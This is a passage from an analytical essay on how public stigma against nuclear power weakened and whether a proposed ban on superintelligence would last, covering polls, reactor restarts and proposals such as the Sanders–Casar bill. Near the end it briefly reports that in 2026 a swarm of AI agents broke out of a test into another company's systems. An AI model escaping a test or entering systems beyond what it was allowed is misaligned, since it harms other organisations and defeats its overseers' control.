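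Germany might also not have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors, since many Germans regarded the two policies as a package. emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary of the research, reports that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The carbon figure may also be too high because the European Union caps total emissions from power plants, so a German coal plant that buys more permits leaves fewer for plants elsewhere. The cap doesn't limit soot, though, which causes most of the cost. The researchers counted deaths only in Germany, although the wind carries pollution across borders.

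The phase-out did reduce the risk of an accident. The Japanese government estimates that Fukushima will cost more than 20 trillion yen, or about €150 billion. At a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the phase-out would break even only if the closed German reactors would otherwise have had an accident that expensive once every 19 to 50 years. Germany had run reactors for about half a century without anything comparable. However, money does not fully measure the loss of a home region.

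WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates that the phase-out had caused an extra 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and about 24,000 early deaths by March 2026 (*The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, 2026). Extending the Jarvis estimate over the same 15 years gives 540 million tonnes and 16,500 deaths. Some of the difference could come from the seven reactors that closed after 2017, so WePlanet's estimate is high but not absurd.

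In Japan the harm seems to have come through prices. In a 2019 study, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi linked higher electricity prices to deaths in cold weather. As Jarvis and colleagues summarise the study, people used less electricity once it became more expensive. The three economists concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

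That conclusion depends on which deaths are attributed to the accident. Hardly any have been traced to radiation, but Fukushima prefecture attributes more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of elderly people, to the hardship that followed the earthquake, tsunami and evacuation. If the nuclear accident caused most of those, the comparison is much closer. A government could also have kept the reactors closed and helped people pay for heating, so the deaths from reduced heating were not an unavoidable result of the shutdown.

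The most ambitious estimate concerns Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues compared how fast the number of reactors grew before and after 1986 in 34 countries that had ever had a nuclear plant. On average, each country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident. Over 38 years, that comes to 389 missing reactors across the 34 countries. They then used satellite measurements from after 2000 to estimate how much a city's air improves when a nuclear plant opens nearby. They put the benefit at about 816,000 years of life per plant, or 318 million years for all the missing ones.

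They rightly warn readers not to take this figure literally. A reactor that opened in 1987 resulted from a decision made in the 1970s. American utilities ordered their last reactors of that era in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, so the slowdown was already coming. Cheaper fossil fuels and weaker growth in demand would also have reduced construction after 1986, and a before-and-after comparison attributes all of that decline to the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise calls the accident just one factor.

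The calculation also seems to credit each of the 389 reactors with the health benefit of a whole plant, though many plants have two or more reactors. That would make the total too high even if Chernobyl had caused the entire slowdown. Still, the draft shows that the possible harm is large. If Chernobyl prevented only a tenth of the missing reactors, and each would have saved half as many years of life as estimated, the loss would still be about 16 million years of life.

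Makarin and colleagues also found that countries that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running longer, and that older reactors of older designs have more incidents. The World Nuclear Association counters that reactors older than 40 years produce as much of their potential output as younger ones. Reliable output is some evidence of good maintenance, but it doesn't show that an old reactor is as safe as a new one.

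### Palisades and the German reactors

Palisades, a reactor on the shore of Lake Michigan, closed in May 2022. Its owner sold it to Holtec, which was supposed to dismantle it. Workers removed the fuel within weeks. Holtec then decided to restart the reactor instead.

To restart Palisades, Holtec needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to restore the plant's permission to operate. It also had to return the equipment to a safe condition and make any upgrades the licence required. Holtec began the application in late 2023, and the plant regained its operating status in August 2025. A federal loan guarantee of $1.52 billion helped pay for the work, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Palisades restart enters final phase*.

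Repairs at Palisades took longer than the paperwork. In 2024 inspectors found damage in the steam generators, where thousands of thin tubes carry heat from the reactor's water to the water that becomes steam. Michigan Public (2025) reported that hundreds of workers spent more than a year taking apart and reassembling major components. Holtec first planned to generate electricity by the end of 2025, then early in 2026. Nuclear Newswire's *Palisades* (2026) reported in July that the February target had passed and the company was no longer giving a date.

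Workers began loading fuel at Palisades at the end of August 2026. Three weeks later they had to stop because one fuel assembly had tilted after the crane released it. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a special machine to retrieve it. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that on 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place and the reactor was sealed, but it had not yet produced any electricity. Two rural electricity cooperatives have agreed to buy everything it generates. Their contract sets a deadline of March 2027, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026).

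After a July inspection, the Commission's staff also reported possible concerns about the plant's "safety-conscious work environment", meaning whether workers feel free to report problems (Nuclear Newswire's *NRC allows alternate approach to removing tilted fuel assembly at Palisades*). This matters more than usual because the plant's owner is behind schedule and has a contract to meet.

Palisades was about as easy a reactor to restart as anyone could hope for. It had been shut for only months when Holtec decided to bring it back, and nobody had cut up the main components. The restart has still taken more than four years. It is probably good value even so. If the project costs twice the federal loan, each megawatt will have cost about a quarter of what it did at Vogtle, although an old reactor will not last as long as a new one.

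Germany's reactors have gone well past that point. With enough time and money, an owner can undo the first steps of a closure, such as removing the fuel and giving up the licence. Once staff leave and maintenance stops, the repairs become more expensive every year. Then crews cut up the pipes, the steam generators and finally the steel vessel that held the fuel. After that, a restart would mean building a new reactor at the old site. In October 2025, contractors blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen, in Bavaria. Polls that year found that a majority of Germans favoured returning to nuclear power.

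The timing of a change in opinion therefore matters as much as its size. Japan left most of its reactors intact, so it could restart some even before the public agreed. If Germany had waited five years before starting to dismantle its plants, it would have paid for guards and maintenance at sites it might never use, but it could have restarted them if it changed its mind. The South Carolina utilities kept some of this flexibility by accident when they left two half-built reactors standing in 2017. In late 2025, the state-owned utility Santee Cooper picked the investment company Brookfield to study whether to finish them.

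### Skills and suppliers

A country can also lose the ability to build reactors while its existing ones keep running. Most of the skills belong to welders, inspectors, engineers and factory managers, who find other work when there are no orders. Nuclear suppliers also have to document every weld and every batch of steel, and few companies keep up that system when they may never get another nuclear customer.

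France never turned against nuclear power as Germany did, but it began no reactors between 1991 and 2007. During construction of the next one, at Flamanville, inspectors found faulty welds and weak spots in the steel of the reactor vessel. In a 2019 report for the French government, Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, listed a widespread loss of skills as one cause of the project's delays. No company in the United States could forge the reactor vessels for the Vogtle plant, so they came from South Korea.

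Fuel suppliers disappeared too. American reactors still got nearly 26 percent of their enriched uranium from Russia in 2025, WMUK reports. Congress banned those imports in 2024 but allowed exceptions until 2028 because other suppliers could not replace them immediately. This dependence on Russia came partly from stigma and partly from the low price of Russian uranium. While Western companies had few orders, Russia kept building reactors at home and abroad, and it now supplies the first reactors of Türkiye, Egypt and Bangladesh.

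Regulators also need practice and enough engineers, which repealing a ban does not provide. The World Nuclear Association warns that agencies in countries such as Belgium and Sweden are experienced in supervising old reactors but may not be equipped to assess new designs.

Workers regain skills with practice, but only if they have another project to go to. The association advises countries to prepare the next reactor while still building the first, so that the crews do not disperse. At its busiest, about 9,000 people worked on the Vogtle site, and by the end they had more experience building this type of reactor than anyone else in the country. When the second reactor entered service in April 2024, no American company had another large reactor for them to build.

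## Which explanations of the reversal hold up

Public opinion on nuclear power has changed much more than construction has, so the main question is why so many people changed their minds. There are at least seven possible causes, and each implies something about when support should have risen, in which countries, among which voters, and what should have happened to other energy sources at the same time. The table compares these implications with the evidence.

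| Cause | When support should rise | Where | Which voters | Rival energy sources | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New need for energy | When energy is scarce or expensive | Countries that lost supplies | All parties | Coal and gas gain too | Good for Europe in 2022, weaker for the United States after 2021 |
| Climate argument | As worry about warming grows | Where that worry is greatest | Left and Green voters first | Coal and gas lose, wind and solar gain | Weak for the public, better for parties and campaign groups |
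| Repaired regulator | After the reform | Japan above all | All parties | No change | Poor, because Japanese opinion turned about nine years late |
| Converted opponents | After well-known opponents switch | Where they are prominent | Left and Green voters first | No change | Fits American Democrats in 2021, but support on the right rose as much or more |
| Rich customers | After September 2024 | United States | No clear pattern | Gas may gain too | Too late to have started the rise |
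| Small reactors | Once people know the designs | Where companies plan them | Left and Green voters first | No change | Weak, because few people have heard of them |
| Time since the last accident | Steadily, from soon after the accident | Last in the country that had it | Young people first | No change | Poor on timing and on age |

None of the seven fits everywhere. The need for energy fits best, but it doesn't explain why support stayed high after energy got cheaper.

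### Sweden

Sweden is a useful case because researchers at the University of Gothenburg have asked a national sample about nuclear power since the 1980s. The table shows the percentage who wanted to use nuclear power in the long term and the percentage who wanted to abolish it. The figures are from Axelsson, Holmberg and Stenman (2025), *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power in Sweden 2024*.

| Year | Use | Abolish |
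|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 44 | 39 |
| 2011 | 35 | 44 |
| 2017 | 26 | 58 |
| 2020 | 31 | 49 |
| 2021 | 40 | 43 |
| 2022 | 54 | 31 |
| 2024 | 50 | 31 |

The answer options changed slightly in 2020, so small differences across that year mean little. Support rose by 9 points between 2020 and 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. It rose by another 14 points in a year when electricity in southern Sweden became very expensive and right-wing parties campaigned for new reactors in a September election. The survey can't separate the effect of the prices from that of the campaign.

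The years since then are more informative. Swedish media mentioned nuclear power 59,544 times in 2022 and only 23,830 times in 2025, according to Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand (2026). Electricity prices fell too. Yet 49 percent of Swedes wanted to use nuclear power in 2025, so support had kept 18 of the 23 percentage points it gained between 2020 and 2022. If people had merely put up with reactors during the crisis, support should have fallen further by then.

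An energy shortage therefore seems able to start a change in opinion that outlasts the shortage. One possible reason is that nothing prompted people with weak opinions to revise them once the subject left the news. Another is that the parties that had endorsed new reactors kept supporting them publicly.

Support grew most among people who placed themselves on the right, from 50 percent in 2020 to 78 percent in 2022. Over the same period it rose from 19 to 34 percent on the left and from 20 to 41 percent among Social Democrats. Among Green voters it was 18 percent in 2020, 12 percent in 2022 and 19 percent in 2024. The survey includes few Greens, so those changes could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a conversion. The Swedish reversal therefore happened without Green voters, whom the climate argument and the converts should have reached first.

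In the mid-1970s, Swedes on the left and right were about equally favourable to nuclear power, according to *Kärnkraftsopinionens ideologiska förankring* (Holmberg and Rönnerstrand, 2025). Nothing about a reactor makes it naturally right-wing, so the later left-right divide probably owes a lot to the parties. The table has no separate row for politicians' signals because they can pass on the effect of any of the other causes. A leader may call for reactors because of high bills, the climate or a large investor, and her voters may follow whatever the reason.

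### Forgetting the accidents

Some people think nuclear power recovered because a generation grew up without the accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *A new generation finds promise in nuclear energy* (2024) reported that nuclear disasters had made most older Americans distrust the technology, but not younger ones. It quoted David Weisman, who has worked to close the Diablo Canyon plant since the 1990s, as saying that old-school environmentalists had grown up with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and that "Gen Zers today did not."

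Acceptance could recover with time because the same people become less afraid as an accident recedes, or because people who remember it die and younger people take their place.

Memories of Fukushima may have been fading all along, but forgetting doesn't explain when opinion turned. If it did, support for nuclear power would have been lowest just after the accident and then climbed. Swedish support was 35 percent about six months after the accident and kept falling until 2017, when it was 26 percent. American support was lowest in 2016. In Japan, support for restarting reactors barely changed for eight years and then jumped.

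The decades after Chernobyl fit the forgetting explanation better. In 1987, the year after the accident, 73 percent of Swedes wanted to abolish nuclear power and 17 percent wanted to use it, according to Rönnerstrand (2026), in *Ännu ett energival*. By 2010 more Swedes wanted to use it than to abolish it. Support has also risen over the long term in Finland. When polling began there about four decades ago, nearly 40 percent of Finns had a negative view of nuclear power and only a quarter had a positive one, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Energy Public Support Remains at All-Time High in Finland*. Support passed 60 percent as the 2020s began. The Finnish utility TVO attributes this partly to its new reactor, Olkiluoto 3, and partly to a better understanding of what reactors offer. TVO has an interest in giving these reasons, but neither involves people forgetting the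 accident.

### Replacing one generation with another

Generational replacement is too slow to explain the rise in support for nuclear power in the 2020s. In a rich country, between 1 and 1.5 percent of adults die each year and a similar share reach adulthood. Over two years, that replaces about 3 percent of the adult population. Support in Sweden rose by 23 points between 2020 and 2022. Replacement alone would have raised it by about 3 points, even if every Swede who died in those years had opposed nuclear power and every new adult had supported it.

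In the United States, generational replacement probably lowered support for nuclear power. In Gallup's poll of March 2026, 40 percent of people aged 18 to 34 wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 51 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 44 percent of those aged 55 or over. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 61 percent of Republicans under 30 wanted more plants, compared with 75 percent of those aged 65 or over. If new adults are 10 points less favourable than the people they replace, five years of replacement lowers national support by less than 1 point. Pew's measure rose by 16 points over five years, so nearly all of the rise must have come from people who changed their minds.

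Older Americans' support for nuclear power predates the 2020s. According to de Kirby and Nordhaus, Americans over 65 support it more often than younger people, even though they were adults during every major accident. This is partly because older people are more often Republican, but even among Republicans, younger people were 11 points less supportive than older people in 2018. The age gap is usually small. A 2019 Pew survey found a difference of only 3 points between the oldest and youngest Americans, and surveys in Japan found none.

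Young Americans are less favourable than older ones on some questions, but they were at least as favourable when Gallup asked about building a plant in the respondent's own area. Fifty percent of people aged 18 to 34 were in favour, compared with 48 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 39 percent of those aged 55 or over. Each group probably had only a few hundred people, so an 11-point difference is barely larger than chance could produce. If the difference is real, older people may still fear living near a reactor, or more of them may own a home whose value they want to protect.

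Young Swedes don't fit the story of a pro-nuclear generation either. Analysgruppen (2026), a group funded by the nuclear industry, found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who would build new reactors if necessary fell from 54 percent in autumn 2022 to 45 percent. Another 42 percent wanted to keep using the existing reactors without building more, and only 4 percent wanted politicians to phase them out. These young people don't seem to stigmatise nuclear power, though they aren't very keen on it.

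Russia seems at first to be a better case for generational replacement. In a survey by the Levada Center, an independent pollster, 30 percent of Russians thought a second Chernobyl could happen in the coming years, down from 69 percent in 2000 (Moscow Times, 2019). Karina Pipiya, a sociologist at Levada, said the generation that remembers the accident was disappearing.

But about a third of Russian adults in 2019 had been children or not yet born in 2000. If none of them had expected another Chernobyl, and all the older people had kept their 2000 opinions, about 46 percent of adults would still have expected one. The actual figure was 30 percent, so at least 16 points of the fall came from older people who had stopped expecting one. Also, the question was about the chance of an accident, and someone can consider an accident unlikely and still dislike reactors.

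### What a cohort study adds

A single survey can't show whether young people differ from old people because of their age (an age effect) or because of when they were born (a cohort effect). In a 2022 survey, for example, every 25-year-old was born in 1997. Repeating the survey helps, but then events that affect everyone at once, such as a war, can also cause a change (a period effect). Because age is always the survey year minus the birth year, no amount of data can fully separate the three effects without a further assumption.

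*Atomkraft, ja tak?* (Hedegaard and Kongshøj, 2025) tests whether Denmark's nuclear debate had a lasting effect on people who were young at the time. Danes argued about nuclear power from about 1975 until 1985, when parliament ruled it out. People form many political views between about 15 and 25, so those who were that age during the debate, born from 1950 to 1970, should be the most hostile. In autumn 2022, Hedegaard and Kongshøj asked 4,873 Danes whether Denmark would have to introduce nuclear power to meet its future energy needs, and compared the answers of four cohorts.

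People born from 1950 to 1970 were the most opposed to nuclear power. On a five-point scale, they were 0.3 points less favourable than people born from 1990 to 2004. People born before 1950 did not differ from the youngest group. If opposition simply rose or fell with age, the oldest and youngest groups would have been at opposite ends.

Danish election surveys from 1979 and 1981 strengthen the argument. In those surveys, older people were more favourable than the young. The young opponents of 1979 belong to the generation that was most opposed in 2022, while people who were over 30 in 1979 had views similar to those of the youngest group in 2022. People seem to have formed their opinions early and kept them. Hedegaard and Kongshøj caution that their survey from a single year can't prove this, and they did not follow the same individuals over time.

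The effect is also small. The 1950–1970 generation made up 37 percent of the people in the analysis. Replacing all of them with people who think like the youngest would take decades and raise the average answer by only about 0.1 points on the five-point scale. Party mattered much more, with left-wing voters 1.1 points less favourable than centre-right voters.

Generational change may affect who opposes nuclear power more than how many people oppose it. Among Danes born from 1950 to 1970, left-wing voters were 1.55 points less favourable than centre-right voters, compared with 0.44 points among the youngest. Concern about the climate was associated with opposition to nuclear power in every cohort, but about half as strongly among the youngest. The link between environmental views and opposition to reactors seems to be weakening as people grow up with the climate debate. If that continues,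 left-wing parties will have less to lose by accepting nuclear power in 2040 than they had in 2020.

### A smaller and newer kind of reactor

Small modular reactors could have changed nuclear power's image, so that people stopped grouping reactors with oil wells and coal plants. De Kirby and Nordhaus suggest that people judge each energy source by a typical example. For solar power, it is a few panels on a roof, even though most solar electricity comes from large industrial sites. For nuclear power, it is a huge plant far from its customers. A small reactor built in a factory by a start-up could become a better-liked example.

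People do prefer small reactors when someone describes them. In a 2015 study that de Kirby and Nordhaus cite, participants read long arguments for and against small reactors and still rated them safer than conventional ones. They were also more likely to support new nuclear plants if the plants were small. In 2019 ecoAmerica found 54 percent support for traditional reactors and 77 percent for new nuclear technology. That result needs more caution because the survey asked people to assume that the claims for the new technology were true, and few people would reject an improved technology under that assumption.

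Support for small reactors came too early to have started the reversal. Gupta and her colleagues wrote in Innovation News Network that, among Americans with an opinion, between 60 and 75 percent had supported small modular reactors since 2018, while support for building conventional reactors stayed below 50 percent until 2021. If small reactors had been improving the image of conventional ones, support for conventional reactors should have started rising sooner. In 2022, 30 percent of respondents were unsure about small reactors and 21 percent were unsure about new conventional plants.

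Most people also know too little about small reactors for the designs to have changed their view of nuclear power. Bisconti found that only about a quarter of Americans have heard of them. *Public Attitudes Towards Small Modular Reactors as an Emerging Field* (2025), which summarises research in six European countries, reports that the public there is also largely unaware of them. Many people saw them as unproven and struggled to see their advantage over large reactors, which produce far more electricity. Those who saw a benefit mostly thought of long-term energy security, which people also see as a benefit of old reactors.

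Much of the reversal concerned old reactors, not new designs. Japanese voters came to accept restarting plants from the last century, and German voters regretted closing theirs.

The image may still affect where companies can build. In their experiment in six European countries, Biten Butorac and colleagues found that people preferred smaller plants and plants farther from their homes. Participants also slightly preferred fusion, which has no history of disasters but doesn't yet produce electricity commercially. Dropping the word "nuclear" from "nuclear fusion" made no significant difference to support. This is some evidence that the word no longer reduces support much, at least when people are considering an unfamiliar technology. Young Americans, who are lukewarm about today's reactors, support building fusion reactors more than older people do, according to the Aspen Global Change Institute's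 *August 2024 Research Review* (2024).

### How stigma leaves people and companies

Sociologists have studied the removal of stigma from groups of people more than from technologies. In a 2016 article, Matthew Clair, Caitlin Daniel and Michèle Lamont compared efforts in the United States to reduce the stigma of HIV/AIDS, mental illness and obesity. Efforts for people with HIV succeeded the most and efforts for obese people the least. Clair and his colleagues found that success depended on, among other things, whether expert knowledge was conclusive, whether respected people spread the new view, and whether the public thought they could develop the condition themselves. They found that removing blame also helped.

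Only part of this explanation applies to nuclear power, because reactors don't suffer from prejudice as people do. Experts had fairly conclusive evidence about deaths per unit of electricity long before public opinion turned, which suggests that conclusive knowledge isn't enough to reverse a stigma. The sense of a shared fate fits better. In 2022 most Europeans had energy bills to worry about, which gave them a personal reason to want reactors that few had in ordinary years.

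In a 2017 article, Christian Hampel and Paul Tracey studied Thomas Cook's travel agency, which upper-class critics in Victorian Britain despised because it took ordinary people to places that the elite considered its own. They argue that the agency escaped its stigma in two steps. It first reduced hostility by showing that its tours were no threat, and then won its critics' support by showing that it was useful to the country.

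Nuclear power seems to have skipped the first step, since most Americans had not concluded that reactors were harmless. In the Oklahoma survey of mid-2022, 53 percent rated both the risks and the benefits of nuclear power as high, and only 20 percent rated the risks low and the benefits high. This is consistent with de Kirby and Nordhaus's finding that perceived benefits predict support better than perceived risks do. It also means that many supporters could become opponents again if the benefits started to look smaller, even if they learned nothing new about the risks.

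### Four other technologies

If needing a technology's benefits reverses its stigma, the same effect should appear with other technologies that people once feared. The table compares four.

| Technology | Who needed it | Alternative | Safer or newer version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In vitro fertilisation | Infertile couples | Often none, for a child of their own | Thousands of healthy births | Widely accepted |
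| Gene therapy | People with severe inherited diseases | Often none | Milder viruses to carry the genes | Recovered in about 18 years |
| Genetically modified crops in the EU | Mainly farmers | Plentiful ordinary food | Gene-edited crops | Still mostly shunned |
| Hydrogen airships | Wealthy ocean travellers | Liners, then aeroplanes | Helium airships | Never returned |

In vitro fertilisation, or fertilising an egg outside the body, is a weak example of a reversal because there was never a long period in which most people shunned it. Before Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978, critics warned of deformed children, and Britain's Medical Research Council had refused to fund the work. She was healthy, which was direct evidence against the fear of deformity, and within weeks polls found that most Americans were in favour. The Catholic Church still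 objects, but the technique now has powerful defenders. When an Alabama court ruling in February 2024 led clinics to suspend treatment, the state's Republican-controlled legislature within three weeks passed a law to protect them.

Gene therapy is closer to nuclear power because it had an accident. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a corrected gene. Regulators stopped the university's trials, and investors lost interest. Several boys in French and British trials later developed leukaemia. But patients with fatal diseases still wanted treatment, and researchers found safer viruses. In December 2017 the United States approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness. In 2025 two teenage boys died of liver failure after a gene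 therapy for muscular dystrophy, but by then the field was useful enough to continue. Regulators asked the manufacturer to stop shipping the treatment and then allowed it again for some patients, while other gene therapies stayed on the market.

Several of the causes that advocates credit for nuclear power's recovery were also present for genetically modified crops, but they did not win the crops acceptance in Europe. The EU created a new food safety authority in 2002, after the beef scandal of the 1990s had discredited the old system. Rich companies sold the seeds, and Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had once helped destroy trial crops, publicly apologised in 2013. European farmers still grow only one such crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. The main thing missing was a benefit that shoppers could notice, since the crops mostly saved farmers work or pesticide. Insulin from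 genetically modified bacteria, which American regulators approved in 1982, met little resistance. Diabetics needed it, although it also helped that the bacteria stayed in a factory.

In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the rules for genetically modified ones. A plant qualifies only if its changes could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Older genetically modified crops stay under the strict rules. A new image, or at least a new legal category, did help gene-edited plants escape the stigma, but it did not remove the stigma from the older crops. Small reactors could likewise escape the stigma of nuclear power without removing it from conventional reactors.

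Hydrogen airships had an accident and a good substitute. The *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey in May 1937, and 36 people died. Germany had designed it to use helium, which doesn't burn, but the United States controlled nearly all the supply and would not export it. Two years later Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane, which was much faster. No one has needed hydrogen airships in the nearly ninety years since, so a lack of time can't explain why they never returned. Stigma may not have been the obstacle either, since aeroplanes would probably have replaced the airships even if the *Hindenburg* had landed safely.

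In these cases, the technologies that recovered had users who needed them badly and had few alternatives. This fits the European evidence from 2022, when nuclear power suddenly looked like one of the few substitutes for Russian gas. It would also explain why a country with cheap gas can approve of reactors in polls without rushing to build them.

But four cases prove very little. Seven possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and four technologies cover at most four of them. It is also easy to decide after a technology has succeeded that there was a strong need for it. Someone writing in 2000 might have said that there was no urgent need for gene therapy, because Gelsinger had been managing his condition with drugs and diet. Italy, Germany, Britain, Spain and Belgium all became more favourable to nuclear power in 2022, but they faced the same war and the same rise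 in gas prices, so they are closer to one case than to five. A better test would be a country where energy became scarce while the main parties stayed hostile to nuclear power, or one where the parties changed sides while energy stayed cheap.

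## How long a taboo on superintelligence would last

If a stigma weakens when people badly need what they have refused, a ban on building superintelligence might weaken for the same reason. No country has such a ban yet, but campaigners and some lawmakers proposed one in 2025 and 2026, and the heads of two leading AI companies proposed weaker limits.

### What people have proposed

The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

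The first signatories of the call to prohibit superintelligence include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on the legal status of AI, reports that about 68,000 people had signed by late 2025. The count had reached only 71,390 by July 2026, so most signatures came in the first few months.

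The prohibition would be conditional. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* reported in September 2026. Their bill covers systems that outperform people in most fields and systems that show warning signs such as evading shutdown or improving themselves, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison, which HK01 likens to the penalty for illegal work on nuclear weapons. It would also pause work on any system trained with more than 10^25 calculations until a new federal department could review it. The bill was still in committee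 in November, but Sanders plans to revive it when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

On 8 September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, according to Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would commit its members to avoiding any work that materially advances towards superintelligence. Only members could own the chips needed to build it, and members could take "Protective Actions" to enforce the rules.

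The companies' own proposals are much milder. Two of them appeared on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out five principles for legislation. Amodei considers halting AI development hard to achieve and undesirable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The table compares what each proposal would stop, and for how long.

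| Proposal | What it would stop | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Developing, deploying, owning or funding superintelligence | Only if Congress passes another law |
| OpenAI | Passing set levels of capability without proven safeguards | Limits rise as safety techniques improve |
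| Amodei | Using a much stronger model to improve the next one | After 60 to 90 days, unless a regulator extends the wait |

### How firmly the public supports a ban

The poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement found that 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is shown to be safe, or should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said never and 34 percent said only after confirmation that people could control it. Only the first group comes close to holding a taboo, because the second would reconsider given enough evidence.

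Support for pausing AI development differed by 20 points between two polls from September 2026. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar plan for a pause. Sixty-eight percent supported it, including 63 percent of Republicans, and 25 percent opposed it (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). In a Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, and 31 percent wanted it to continue (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

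The wording may explain much of the gap. In the Politico poll, the answer in favor of continuing development mentioned great benefits for humanity, while voters asked about the bill were judging a safety measure. If so, support for a ban shrinks when people think about what they would give up. Public First, the research firm that ran the Politico poll, asked the same question in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Across those five countries and the United States, between 45 and 51 percent favored a pause. Nearly half of Trump's voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

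A third poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, suggests that opponents of AI feel more strongly than its supporters. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 17 percent of respondents called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good. One in three saw a high risk of human extinction. But half said AI was good for them personally, and people who benefit from a technology may tire of restrictions on it.

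### A statement is not yet a taboo

Political scientists define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for people or states with a given identity. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) summarises Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's account of how norms spread between countries. Campaigners first argue for a new standard. If they persuade enough governments, many others adopt it quickly, and eventually people take it for granted.

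The call to prohibit superintelligence is at the beginning of this process. A prohibition would bind the leading AI companies and the governments of the countries where they work, and none of them has accepted one. The Future of Life Institute's earlier appeal, an open letter published in March 2023, asked AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months, and no leading laboratory did.

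A taboo also makes it shameful to weigh the benefits of an act, but people are not yet ashamed to weigh the benefits of superintelligence. Amodei does so in his essays, and most readers consider this responsible. They would react very differently if a president published an essay on the advantages of a nuclear first strike.

### The argument from nuclear power

If campaigners did establish a taboo on superintelligence, a pessimist could argue from nuclear power that it would not last. The stigma on reactors weakened when people felt the need for the energy they supply, most clearly in Europe in 2022. Superintelligence promises much more than electricity, and rival companies and governments already want it. On this argument, a taboo would give way when a competitor seemed to be getting ahead or a crisis made the benefits look urgent.

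The history of reactors only partly supports this argument. In the United States the stigma lasted about forty years, from the late 1970s to about 2020, and it outlasted several periods of expensive energy. It still affects where a company can build, since most Americans oppose a nuclear plant in their own area. Austria still rejects nuclear power even after losing much of its Russian gas, but it can buy electricity from its neighbours, some of which run reactors. Refusing is therefore easy for Austria, and a rule that is easy to keep can last a long time.

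People disagree about how much a ban on superintelligence would give up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, patients would press for superintelligence as they once pressed for gene therapy.

Ordinary voters might not feel the lack of superintelligence as they would feel a doubled gas bill, because nobody has ever used it. Most supporters of a ban would also allow other AI to continue. Miotti, for example, wants to exempt AI for defence and science. The ban would then deprive people only of what superintelligence could do beyond the best AI still allowed, which could be a little or an enormous amount.

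Companies and governments want superintelligence for a different reason, to gain an advantage over rivals. Permitted AI can't provide that advantage, because the rivals would have it too. Companies' share prices also depend on expectations of further breakthroughs, as TechRadar points out in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. So the pessimist's claim that people already feel the benefit is true of the few who could break the ban, but doubtful for everyone else.

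A crisis could also make a taboo stronger. The gas shortage of 2022 helped nuclear power, but the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl hurt it. The AI crisis of 2026 was also an accident. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems, and more calls for restrictions followed.

A ban on superintelligence could collapse faster than the comparison with nuclear power suggests. A country that changes its mind about nuclear power still needs years to act on it, as the slow restart at Palisades shows. An AI company that stopped just short of superintelligence would keep its chips and staff, and might be only months away from building it. If its management lost faith in the ban, others would have little time to respond.

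### Why a single violation matters more

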